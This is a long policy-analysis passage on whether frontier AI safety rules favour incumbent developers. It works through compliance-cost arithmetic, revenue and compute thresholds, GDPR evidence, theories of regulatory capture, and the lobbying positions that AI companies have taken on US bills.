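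Their model has one dominant firm and many small ones that follow its price. Suppose a rule raises the small firms' cost of making one more unit by m and the dominant firm's average cost by a. The small firms cut their output, so the dominant firm can raise its price by a fraction k of m and still sell as much as before. It gains if this increase, km, exceeds a. In the model, k = 1 / (1 + d/((1 − s)f)), where s is the dominant firm's market share, and d and f measure how sharply customers cut their purchases and small firms expand, respectively, when the price rises.

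With invented values of s = 0.6, d = 1 and f = 2, k is 0.44. A rule that adds $1 to the small firms' unit costs would benefit the dominant firm as long as its own average cost rises by less than 44 cents. If customers could easily switch to something outside the market, k would be close to zero and the dominant firm would probably lose from the rule. Salop and Scheffman cite an industry-wide wage agreement that raised costs more for small firms, which relied on labour, than for large firms, which relied on machines.

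A safety report is a fixed cost, while a wage agreement raises costs that vary with output. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, note that the traditional theory of raising rivals' costs concerned variable costs. Once a developer has written its report, answering another query costs no more than before, so the report gives it no reason to raise prices or sell less. A fixed cost therefore helps the leading developers only if it causes a rival to close, cancel a model or never start.

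### A $20 million rule

Suppose compliance costs every developer $20 million a year, enough to employ 50 specialists at $400,000 each. The largest company in the table has four times Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026.

| Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Share if companies below $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $68 billion | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
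| $501 million | 4% | 4% |
| $499 million | 4% | 0% |
| $50 million | 40% | 0% |

Without an exemption, the smallest company could hardly pay for compliance out of its sales. But young AI companies are funded mostly by investors. If this one had raised $1 billion, compliance would use up 2 per cent of that each year, which would be a burden but probably wouldn't put it out of business. The cost would be much more dangerous for a company that had grown slowly on its own earnings.

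The exemption protects the smallest companies and puts the heaviest burden on those just above the revenue threshold. If a company keeps 15 per cent of its revenue as profit before compliance costs, it earns $75 million at $499 million of revenue but only $55 million after compliance costs at $501 million. Its profit doesn't return to $75 million until revenue reaches $633 million. A company that expected to spend years in that range might prefer to stop growing, or to sell itself to a larger developer that already has a compliance department. The effect would be small for a company that triples its revenue every year, because it would pass through the range in less than three months.

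According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, most of the duties in California's SB 53 apply only to developers whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A company that passes $500 million in March therefore has until January to prepare, and a small laboratory that belongs to a large company is not exempt.

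Compute thresholds cover more companies over time, even if none of them grows. In December 2023, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) counted two models trained with more than 10^25 operations. By spring 2025, Epoch AI had counted 30, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to a bill drafted by Anthropic that uses this threshold. In October 2026 he wrote that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the cutoff at about one-hundredth of the computation used to train today's leading models.

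Sacks would be right about a rule that used only the compute threshold. Anthropic's June 2026 framework also had a test of revenue or research spending, which would exempt nearly all start-ups. His objection is much weaker if the bill keeps that test.

### Weeks of waiting

A start-up that has finished a model but cannot sell it yet still has to pay its staff and chip suppliers. If it spends $40 million a month, each week of waiting costs it about $9 million, so a delay of just over two weeks would cost as much as complying with the $20 million rule for a year. A large developer can support itself with revenue from its older models while it waits.

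Waiting for a review also adds directly to the time a fast follower needs. In the earlier example, a follower with $100 million could match a $1 billion model after 25 months if the training computation required fell threefold a year. If compliance takes K million dollars out of its training budget, that time grows by ln(100/(100 − K)) / ln(3) years, which is about three days if K is 1 and about two and a half months if K is 20. A 30-day review adds 30 days, about nine times the delay caused by a $1 million compliance bill.

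An unpredictable wait is worse than a long but predictable one. If reviews usually take two weeks but sometimes take three months, the start-up needs $120 million in reserve to be safe, even though a typical review costs it $18 million. Investors may refuse to provide money that will probably sit unused.

A review that delays every model equally leaves the leaders no further ahead. A review need not delay anyone if officials test a model while the developer is still running its own tests. The three American state laws impose no waiting period. The voluntary government access described in the June 2026 executive order would cost this start-up $39 million if it lasted the full 30 days and none of it overlapped with the company's own work.

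### What happened in other industries

The best recent evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a European Union privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and other services. Throughout 2018 they visited more than 27,000 popular websites through a connection that made them appear to be in France, and recorded which suppliers each site used.

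One week after the law took effect, the websites' use of suppliers had fallen by 15 per cent. Sites were more likely to keep the big suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17 per cent, mainly because Google and Facebook gained share. In the market as a whole, both changes had disappeared by the end of the year. But in advertising, which regulators watched most closely, concentration rose by 25 per cent and was still 6 per cent higher at the end of the year. In *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose.

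It is hard to know how long the effect would have lasted under a stricter regulator. Websites had been adding suppliers for years before the law, so some of the recovery may be that trend continuing. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites may have relaxed once they saw this.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites favoured large suppliers because those suppliers offered better products or a lower legal risk, so compliance costs may not have caused the concentration. The same could happen in AI if hospitals or banks were held responsible for the models they used. A small developer could then lose customers even if it had spent nothing on compliance. An exemption might make this worse, because the developer would have no audit to show customers.

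*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found a much larger effect among mobile apps. It tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left when GDPR took effect, and the rate of new launches fell by 47 per cent. In the paper's model, developers launch an app if they expect its revenue to exceed the cost of development, but they can't reliably predict which apps will succeed. GDPR raised that cost and reduced revenue, which deterred future successes as well as weak apps. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the total. The researchers estimate that consumers' benefit from apps would fall by 32 per cent in the long run.

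Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) think Google caused most of the app departures from its store. In December 2017 Google announced that it would remove outdated apps, and the number in its store fell by 116,654 in a single day the following March, before the privacy law took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store lost only about a tenth of its apps after the law, roughly as many as it had lost before. Better screening by Google could also explain some of the fall in new apps.

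That criticism makes the figure of one third unreliable as a measure of the law's effect, but it does not account for the results of a survey of 650 German developers that Janßen and colleagues ran in October 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey covered only developers who were still in business, so it may understate the harm. Still, apps are a poor guide to frontier AI, because a few thousand euros in legal fees can make an app that earns almost nothing not worth keeping but will not deter a company that has raised $500 million to train a model.

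Across the American economy, mid-sized firms, rather than the smallest ones, spent the largest share of their wage bills on regulatory compliance between 2002 and 2014. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimated these shares by classifying 19,636 work tasks by how closely they related to regulation, then using a government survey of 1.2 million workplaces. The average share was between 1.3 and 3.3 per cent, depending on how broadly compliance was defined. It was highest at firms with about 500 employees, where it was 47 per cent higher than at the smallest firms and 18 per cent higher than at the largest.

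The share of the wage bill spent on compliance was therefore about 25 per cent higher at the largest firms than at the smallest, the reverse of what the simple fixed-cost argument predicts. Trebbi and colleagues found that the share rises with firm size at first because small firms are exempt from some rules. It falls again above 500 employees because large firms can hand the work to specialists. They also cite European research linking exemptions to too many small firms and too few medium-sized ones, as one would expect if companies stay small to avoid a threshold. An AI developer with several hundred employees would be near the middle of the range, where the share is highest. However, the study includes only existing firms, so it leaves out those that regulation kept from starting.

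Small firms seem to do worst where they need approval before they can sell anything. A 1990 study by Thomas, which Trebbi and colleagues cite, found that the US Food and Drug Administration's rules had large negative effects on small drug companies. But compliance is not always a fixed cost that a large company can ignore. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive told shareholders in 2014 that the bank would have added 13,000 employees for regulation, compliance and control in three years. At $100,000 each, they would cost $1.3 billion a year.

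In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) sees a pattern in which laws that target a new technology, from the printing press to AI, end up entrenching incumbents. Dickinson would rely mainly on general law, such as the law on fraud and on compensation for harm, which would spare small developers from reports and audits. But a serious lawsuit costs millions whatever the size of the defendant, and a small developer is less likely to survive one.

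### What frontier AI rules might cost

Published estimates of the cost of complying with frontier AI rules are far below $20 million a year, but they are forecasts, not records of what developers spent. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several language models to read New York's RAISE Act and estimate the hours of work it would require. The bill still required outside audits at the time. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, opposed the bill.

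The Commerce Department under President Biden proposed a rule that would have required frontier developers to report to the government every three months. The department estimated that this would take a total of 5,000 hours a year and apply to at most 15 companies. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) divides those hours among the 15 companies. The Future Society, which wanted stricter European rules, estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's 2023 draft rules for general-purpose AI. That draft was the most burdensome version under negotiation and came before the final Act and its code of practice.

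The table compares these estimates with the $140 million that a run of 10^26 operations would cost at the chip prices assumed earlier. It values compliance work at $200 an hour.

| Rule | Who made the estimate | Cost to one developer | Share of a $140 million training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed US reporting rule | Commerce Department | 333 hours a year | 0.05% |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 version | Rinehart, using language models | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, then 280 to 1,600 a year | 0.15% to 0.4% in the first year |
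| EU AI Act, 2023 draft | The Future Society | About €1.4 million per model | About 1% |

The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) estimated that enforcing California's SB 53 would cost the state's justice department about $2 million a year, but gave no figure for developers. The final law should cost developers less than SB 1047, the bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and fined developers up to 10 per cent of a model's computing cost for a first violation. A developer that spent $140 million on computing for a training run could have been fined up to $14 million, even if it had no revenue. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

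These sums would be trivial for the leading developers. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, forecast that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, and The Future Society's compliance estimate of €1.4 million is little more than a thousandth of that. Compliance is also much like a fixed cost in The Future Society's estimates. It rises from about €0.8 million for a model trained with 10^24 operations to €1.4 million for one trained with 10^26, while the total investment rises from €61 million to €2 billion.

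The Future Society's percentages probably understate the burden on a newcomer, because they are shares of an investment that includes the full price of buying the chips. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, it estimates compliance costs at 0.42 per cent of €234 million, or about €1 million. A start-up that rented its chips might pay only $14 million for the same run, so compliance would add 7 or 8 per cent to its computing bill. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that the EU Act could cost up to €400,000 or add 17 per cent to development costs. Small projects could face much higher percentages than large ones, since a bill of €400,000 is 17 per cent of a €2.4 million project but only about 0.3 per cent of a $140 million training run.

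All these figures are uncertain. Rinehart used three language models to estimate the hours needed to comply with the Commerce Department's rule, and got 280, 380 and 1,140. Industry groups called the official figure much too low, and a 2018 federal review found large errors in such estimates, both too high and too low. Counting hours also leaves out the costs of delay, better security and any changes to the model. But the estimates would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion for existing laws. Ten times Rinehart's highest figure would be $5.6 million, about 1 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that the final RAISE Act covers.

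A rule can still cost a newcomer more than a leader if the leader already complies. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, compared a draft of the European code with the leading companies' existing practices and commitments. Where they match, the code adds almost nothing to a leader's costs, while a newcomer has to set up the required practices from scratch. This gives leaders a reason to support rules based on their own practices. A sensible regulator would likely write such rules too, because existing practices are evidence that the rules are workable.

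### Open-weight developers

A developer that publishes a model's weights can meet any requirement that applies before release, such as testing the model, writing a report or paying for an audit. Outsiders can also check its results more easily than those for a closed model. After release, however, the developer cannot switch off other people's copies, see how they use them, or stop them from training the safeguards out of the model. A rule that requires any of these three things therefore in effect bans publishing weights.

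An open-weight developer could easily meet a shutdown duty that covered only the copies it ran itself, but could never meet one that extended to copies on other people's computers. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a model, to have the ability to shut it down fully. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that SB 53 asked developers only to disclose whether they could shut a model down.

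European law gives open-weight developers a partial exemption. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* says that providers of general-purpose models must respect copyright law and, unless they qualify as open source, document certain information. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, the exemption from documentation ends if a model poses a systemic risk, and it never covers the duty to have a copyright policy. Secure Privacy estimates that between 5 and 15 companies have systemic-risk models. Small open projects therefore avoid most of the paperwork, but an open model strong enough to threaten the leaders' business is likely to lose the exemption.

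The European Union's AI Office can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, as The EU AI Act Newsletter explains. An open-weight developer can only delete the weights from its own website and ask others to do the same. The law would be fairer to these developers if compliance required only those steps, not the removal of every copy.

Open-weight developers also earn little or nothing from each download, so they have less revenue to cover even modest compliance costs. This is a serious problem for an independent laboratory, but not for Amazon, which can pay from its other businesses. An exemption based on revenue addresses this reasonably well, particularly if it counts affiliates' revenue, as California's does.

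No exemption resolves the conflict between safety and competition, because being unable to recall a published model is dangerous as well as inconvenient for regulators. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a government has good reason to stop its publication, even though closed developers would benefit. Most other models are less dangerous, so losing a cheap competitor would be harder to justify.

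### When a safety rule entrenches the leaders

A safety rule is most likely to entrench the leading developers when it delays or deters the competitors behind them. The clearest example is a rule that requires approval before release but sets no deadline for the regulator to decide. A fixed compute threshold has a similar effect as training gets cheaper, because it gradually extends to companies far behind the frontier. A rule requiring developers to be able to shut down even downloaded copies of their models would remove open-weight competitors altogether, because they can't control those copies.

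A rule will do little to protect the leading developers if its cost is small compared with the cost of training, if it applies only to companies that can easily pay, or if enough competitors remain after one gives up. Three strong competitors may hold prices down almost as well as four, but losing the only competitor would matter a great deal.

Some safety rules might even help small developers. Salop and Scheffman point out that customers can be better off paying a higher price if the change that raised it also makes the product more valuable to them. People already know the leading AI companies, so an audit that customers trust may help an unknown developer more than it helps those companies. The privacy law gives some reason for doubt, since websites turned to the big suppliers, but those websites had no simple certificate showing which small suppliers were safe.

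By these standards, the laws in California, New York and Illinois are unlikely to do much to entrench incumbents. They impose no waiting period, and their main duties fall on companies for which the estimated costs are minor. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is at the other extreme, because it would require a pause and approval before release. The FRONTIER Act is closer to the state laws, because only very large developers would have to hire a licensed evaluator. Its emergency orders are the main risk to a smaller developer, since a 45-day suspension would cost the start-up that spends $40 million a month about $59 million.

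## How regulated companies come to shape their regulators

The cost of a safety rule to a small developer depends on the rule's threshold, deadlines and exemptions, and companies lobby over all three. Critics of licensing fear that the leading developers will win so many of these arguments that the regulator ends up serving their interests. Economists have disagreed for more than fifty years about how often this happens and how anyone could prove it.

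### A few companies against millions of customers

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries turn the government's powers to ban, compel, tax and subsidise to their own use. This challenged the view that governments regulate to correct market failures. He wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly to benefit it. His article became the standard reference for regulatory capture, although he never used the phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

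Stigler's explanation starts from the economist Mancur Olson's work on why small groups organise more easily than large ones, according to ProMarket (2021), a University of Chicago publication. In a hypothetical case, a rule lets three developers charge their 100 million customers an extra $1.5 billion a year. Each customer loses $15 a year, which is too little to justify the time needed to study the rule. Each developer gains $500 million, so it can easily pay for lobbyists, campaign donations and jobs for officials who leave government. Politicians therefore hear far more from the developers than from the customers.

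Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) turned this into a formal model and found that the industry gains less than Stigler's famous sentence suggests, because the losers start to fight back. A regulator who wants political support raises the price only until a further increase would lose as much support from customers as it gains from the industry. At the price a monopolist would choose, a small increase adds nothing to profit but still annoys customers, so the regulator sets a lower price.

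For example, suppose an industry sells 10 − x units when it charges x dollars above cost. Its profit is x(10 − x), which peaks at $25 when x is 5. If each extra dollar on the price loses the regulator as much support as $4 of industry profit gains it, the regulator maximises x(10 − x) − 4x and chooses x = 3. The industry then earns $21. If its opponents were better organised, each extra dollar would lose the regulator more support, so it would choose a lower price and the industry would earn less.

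Peltzman has since restated Stigler's claim in less absolute terms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives his example, the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which aimed to make banks safer but led many small ones to close.

There are few frontier developers, as Stigler's theory requires, but the companies that a strict licence would hurt are also rich and well organised. They include chipmakers, investors in start-ups, and large companies that publish open-weight models. They would fight a rule that favoured three of their competitors. A campaign for weaker rules would meet less resistance, because most of the industry could join it and the future victims of an AI accident don't yet know who they are. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) makes a similar point about industries in general, that companies can agree on deregulation more easily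 than on a barrier that helps some of them and harms others.

### Moral campaigners and those who profit

The economist Bruce Yandle explained in 1983 how a rule can attract two different groups of supporters. Baptists in the American South wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited from the same ban because it closed their legal competitors on Sundays. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and the bootleggers could quietly reward the politicians for passing it, without the two groups ever having to meet.

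The R Street Institute applies this theory to AI and casts safety advocates as the Baptists, which would make the leading developers the bootleggers. The comparison may explain why a proposal gets support, but it doesn't show that the proposal is bad. A model could help someone make a weapon whether or not its developer's rivals would like it banned.

Sincere safety campaigners and developers seeking protection from competition should disagree about the details of regulation, and their disagreements can help reveal the motive behind a rule. The campaigners would want the strictest duties to fall on the most capable models, while the developers would want duties that they already meet and trailing competitors do not. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act fits the developers' motive poorly, since the leading developers would give up a lot for that protection if they had to stop training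 their next models.

### Influence without favours

Companies can also influence a regulator who wants nothing from them. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner called one way of doing this "information capture". As Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, companies with large resources can submit so much technical material that they gain an advantage over everyone else. Companies can also withhold material that would hurt them.

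In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, James Kwak describes another route, cultural capture. Officials spend so much time with an industry, or admire it so much, that they adopt its worldview. They then advance the industry's agenda while sincerely believing they are serving the public. An official who constantly hears that safety rules will let China win may stop asking whether a particular rule would slow anyone down.

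Several features of AI make these routes easier. Developers know far more than officials do about their training data, failed tests and unreleased models. Experts interviewed by Wei, Ezell and colleagues for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* complained that companies withhold such information, and one noted that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. A regulator may therefore have to rely on a developer to say how dangerous its model is, although the developer will lose money if it says the model is very dangerous.

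Developers also design many of the tests. Under the three state laws, each large developer writes its own safety framework, so it largely chooses the standard others will judge it by. That standard may be a good one, but the developer can also choose what is easy to measure. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues that companies treat the diversity of people in generated images as the main measure of ethics, even though it covers only a small part of the harm. A former congressional staffer said that debating technical details with AI companies was like debating the armed forces about their own statistics.

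Outside evaluators would help only if they were independent. The people who test AI models often attend the same events as the developers, and under the FRONTIER Act, developers would choose their own evaluators.

Governments have few people who could check the companies' work. Industry has funded some technical advisers in Congress, and the former staffer said that offices with more technical expertise were sometimes less likely to support the most extreme rules. The funding may have influenced the advisers, or they may have recognised that the rules were bad.

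People also move between government and industry, which economists call the revolving door. Officials who hope to work for a developer have a reason not to offend it. One of Wei's interviewees expected companies to compete to hire whoever wrote the first rules, which may also give officials a reason to make those rules complicated. Another compared AI to nuclear power in the 1950s, when few credible experts were both independent of the industry and unwilling to work for it later. An agency that refused to hire anyone with such ties would have trouble finding staff who understood the models.

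### What it takes to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss speak of regulatory capture only if the steering of regulation is repeated and results from the industry's own intent and action. They set three requirements for proving it:

1. A description of the public interest that is specific enough for others to dispute.
2. Evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Evidence that the industry meant to cause the change, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused much of it.

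Suppose a legislature plans to require a safety test, then drops it after developers object. To prove capture, a critic would have to show that the test was worth its cost (for example, that it would prevent $200 million of damage for $50 million) and produce evidence, such as emails or drafts, that the developers' lobbying probably changed the result. If legislators dropped the test because an independent laboratory had found it useless, their decision would not be capture, even if the developers welcomed it.

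The third requirement rules out the most common argument, that an industry benefited and so must have been responsible. The economist Roger Noll observed that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. Motive is not enough either. Carpenter and Moss compare relying on motive to convicting a son of his father's murder because the two had argued a few days earlier.

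A letter that scholars have long quoted as proof of capture fails this test. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated American railways. Olney predicted that the commission would come to share the railways' view as it got older. The letter shows only that he expected capture. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which Kahn helped to abolish, comes closest to meeting all three requirements, but they say that proof that the airlines caused the policy remains elusive even there.

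Some apparent cases of capture have other explanations. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasting, and historians blamed existing stations that wanted to keep out competitors. Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to their book, reports that a new study found essentially no evidence for this explanation. Every major interest group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, had supported the decision.

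Honest persuasion and incompetence can also look like capture. Companies may persuade officials to adopt a rule that is better for the public. In a chapter on complicated industries, Nolan McCarty shows that regulators who care only about the public may still favour companies, because they need the companies' information and the alternatives, a ban or no regulation, may be worse. Incompetence and contradictory instructions can also produce bad rules without industry influence. Many people considered the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, a clear case of capture. Christopher Carrigan found that voters and legislators had also pushed it towards the industry, and that Congress had given it potentially incompatible aims.

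The standard is strict, and Carpenter and Moss accept that it will miss some real cases, since companies rarely write down a plan to harm the public. ProMarket suggests the legislature's intent as one possible benchmark, because courts already compare agencies' decisions with it. That would work poorly for frontier AI at present, because there is no federal licensing statute to compare decisions with and the benchmark cannot reveal capture of the legislature itself.

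### What studies of AI policy have found

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with American experts from government, universities and civil society. None of those they contacted worked for a company developing general-purpose models. The interviewers showed each expert a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Agenda-setting, or steering what policymakers discuss, came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10, and control of information in 9.

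Most of the experts feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed using rules to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it mattered. One said that AI companies had not yet made money from their products and so were not trying to use regulation to keep out competitors. The other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run cost a billion dollars.

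The first reason is out of date, now that Anthropic takes in $17 billion a quarter. The second still holds at the frontier, but not for a follower that spends much less. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The interviews are better evidence of how companies seek influence than of how often they succeed, because the sample was small and not random, and the interviews took place before any of the three state laws existed.

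Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles. Researchers had shared 25 of these in a private discussion forum. The other 75 were Reuters articles from three periods around international AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025. Birhane and colleagues found 249 instances, and only 11 articles contained none. The most common argument against rules, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles.

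The choice of articles strongly affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the forum but in only 3 per cent of those from Reuters. The categories were also hard to apply. Two people read each article. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, partly agreed on 44 and disagreed completely on 35, before settling their differences by discussion.

The list is also much broader than Carpenter and Moss's definition, because it includes breaking copyright law and exaggerating what a product can do, neither of which requires influence over a regulator. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Their count shows that news coverage of AI policy reports a lot of corporate pressure, but it can't show how much of that pressure worked.

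Tran and colleagues tested one route, the written comments that anyone can send to American federal agencies. They collected comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, and analysed 2,664 after removing duplicates and very short ones. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. If companies were overwhelming officials with technical evidence, their comments should have cited more of it than other groups' comments did.

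Businesses did not stand out for citing themselves either. Just 38 organisations made more than half of all self-citations, and 13 of them were civil society groups and 9 were universities. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture.

The result is useful but narrow, because a developer's most valuable information is usually unpublished. It would not appear as a citation, and the company can present it in a private meeting. Earlier research on other industries, which the study reviews, found that businesses had a disproportionate effect on final rules. A company that officials already listen to may not need to cite many sources. The study could not measure whether any comment changed a rule, because many of the proposals have not led to a rule.

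### Two opposite charges

People who warn of capture in AI often mean opposite things. Some fear that leading developers will get strict rules that keep out rivals, which was Stigler's main concern. Others fear that the industry will get weak rules, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. They think this has become the more common kind in recent decades, as governments have adopted more health, safety and environmental rules that companies want to escape.

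R Street worries that talk about safety will justify too much regulation. Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge made the opposite argument in 2025. According to Tran and colleagues, they showed that technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies. For example, a developer might say that its own monitoring system makes an outside inspection unnecessary.

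Some kinds of evidence would help to tell the two apart:

| Evidence | If the aim is to exclude rivals | If the aim is to spare the industry |
|---|---|---|
| What the leaders request in private | Duties that smaller rivals cannot meet | Lighter duties, delays or no law |
| Who objects to the result | Followers and new companies | Safety campaigners and likely victims |
| Who has to change their practices | Mostly the followers | Hardly anyone |
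| What an impartial expert would change | Remove costs that add no safety | Restore tests or penalties that officials dropped |

Companies' private requests are probably the best evidence, since a company risks little by supporting regulation in public. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI rules in public are much less supportive in private. This favours the second charge, though a company could sincerely oppose a bill because it preferred a better one.

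The former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed suggested that large companies may want the law to require only what they already do. Such a rule would fit both charges, because it would be too weak to make the leading companies safer and still costly for a newcomer. It could also be a reasonable first step if the leaders' practices are good and the newcomer's are dangerous.

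New York's RAISE Act no longer requires outside audits. The charge that the law serves to shut out competitors is weak, because it costs the developers it covers so little. The charge that companies got the law weakened is more plausible, but to prove it a critic would have to show that the audits were worth their cost and that the companies' lobbying probably got them removed.

### Whether the argument proves too much

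A simple version of the capture argument, that governments should not regulate because companies influence regulators, would count equally against food inspections and drug trials. It would also count against leaving the rules to industry, since companies have the most influence over rules they write themselves. Developers powerful enough to get any law they like could also prevent one, so the absence of regulation may be a result of capture too. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, federal agencies stopped states from applying their mortgage laws to national banks.

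Stigler's evidence doesn't require the conclusion that regulation always does more harm than the problem it is meant to fix. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) rejects that conclusion, while accepting that private interests distort regulation. Moss and Carpenter compare a rule's benefit with its ordinary cost plus the harm that capture adds. If the benefit is greater, they call the capture weak, and the rule is still worth having. If the benefit is smaller, capture is strong, and the government should repeal or replace the rule.

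The test costs $50 million and prevents $200 million of damage. If lobbyists weaken it so that it prevents only $100 million, C is $100 million and the public still gains $50 million. If they weaken it until it prevents only $30 million, the public loses $20 million and would be better off without it. The same calculation applies to lost competition. If the test worked perfectly but drove out a follower whose low prices saved customers $500 million, C would be $500 million and the public would lose $350 million overall.

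Moss and Carpenter suspect that weak capture is widespread and strong capture rare. Their evidence comes from older industries and mostly from established American agencies, which had courts, journalists and rival interest groups watching them. A new AI regulator might have less protection from capture at first, particularly if it worked in secret.

A narrower form of the capture argument survives this objection. Companies will spend more on influencing officials who have more to give. In the earlier example, a scarce licence was worth $10 billion to its holder, while complying with a disclosure law might cost a large developer $20 million a year. The licence therefore attracts much more lobbying, especially if officials can grant or refuse it for vague reasons. This is a good argument against licences with vague criteria, but a much weaker one against disclosure laws or a licence with a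 clear test.

The risk of regulatory capture is also an argument against having no statute if officials still intervene, as the White House did in the summer of 2026. Developers then had just as much reason to seek officials' favour, and their rivals had no published standard they could use to challenge a decision.

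## What AI companies have asked governments for

Since 2023, the leading American AI developers have sometimes asked for rules that could keep out rivals, but more often for rules that would lighten their own obligations. Companies rarely admit that they want a rule because it will hurt a competitor, so several years of requests are better evidence of their motives than any single speech.

| Date | Company | Measure | Position | Likely effect on the company | Likely effect on smaller rivals |
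|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | OpenAI | Federal licensing agency | Proposed it | Needs a licence it could probably get | A barrier for any company nearing the frontier |
| July–August 2024 | Anthropic | California SB 1047 | Asked for a weaker bill, then gave cautious support | Fewer penalties before any harm | Same relief if they trained very costly models |
| August 2024 | OpenAI, Google, Meta | California SB 1047 | Opposed it | No audits or fines | Same relief if they trained very costly models |
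| June–December 2025 | Anthropic | New York RAISE Act | Criticised the bill, then welcomed the final law | Little new work | Few duties for small companies |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | California SB 53 | Asked the state to accept federal or European commitments instead | Little new work | No help to a rival without such commitments |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | California SB 53 | Endorsed it | Little new work | Few duties below $500 million in revenue |
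| April 2026 | OpenAI | Illinois SB 3444 | Supported it | Protection from the largest damages claims | Same protection if they are frontier developers |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Federal tests before release | Requested them | Delays it can afford | Delays that could be much more harmful, if the tests cover them |
| October 2026 | Anthropic | Its own draft federal bill | Circulated it in Congress | Officials find it harder to stop its models | Same protection, and cheap audits |
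| November 2026 | Anthropic | Waiting period before using new frontier models in AI research | Proposed it | Slower progress | More time to catch up |

### OpenAI and the licence it stopped asking for

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away. He also asked for safety standards and independent audits, and said that new rules should not hold back small companies or open-source projects. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two months earlier, and no competitor had matched it. Most start-ups would not have needed a licence under Altman's proposal, but any company trying to catch up with OpenAI eventually would have.

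OpenAI gave up on the licence surprisingly easily if it wanted it mainly as a barrier to competitors. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied European officials not to treat general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk, a label that carried heavy obligations under the EU's AI Act. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Altman may have dropped the idea because it had no chance under President Trump, whose administration was hostile to regulation. But OpenAI had already fought a California safety bill in 2024, when Joe Biden was president and Democrats ran the state.

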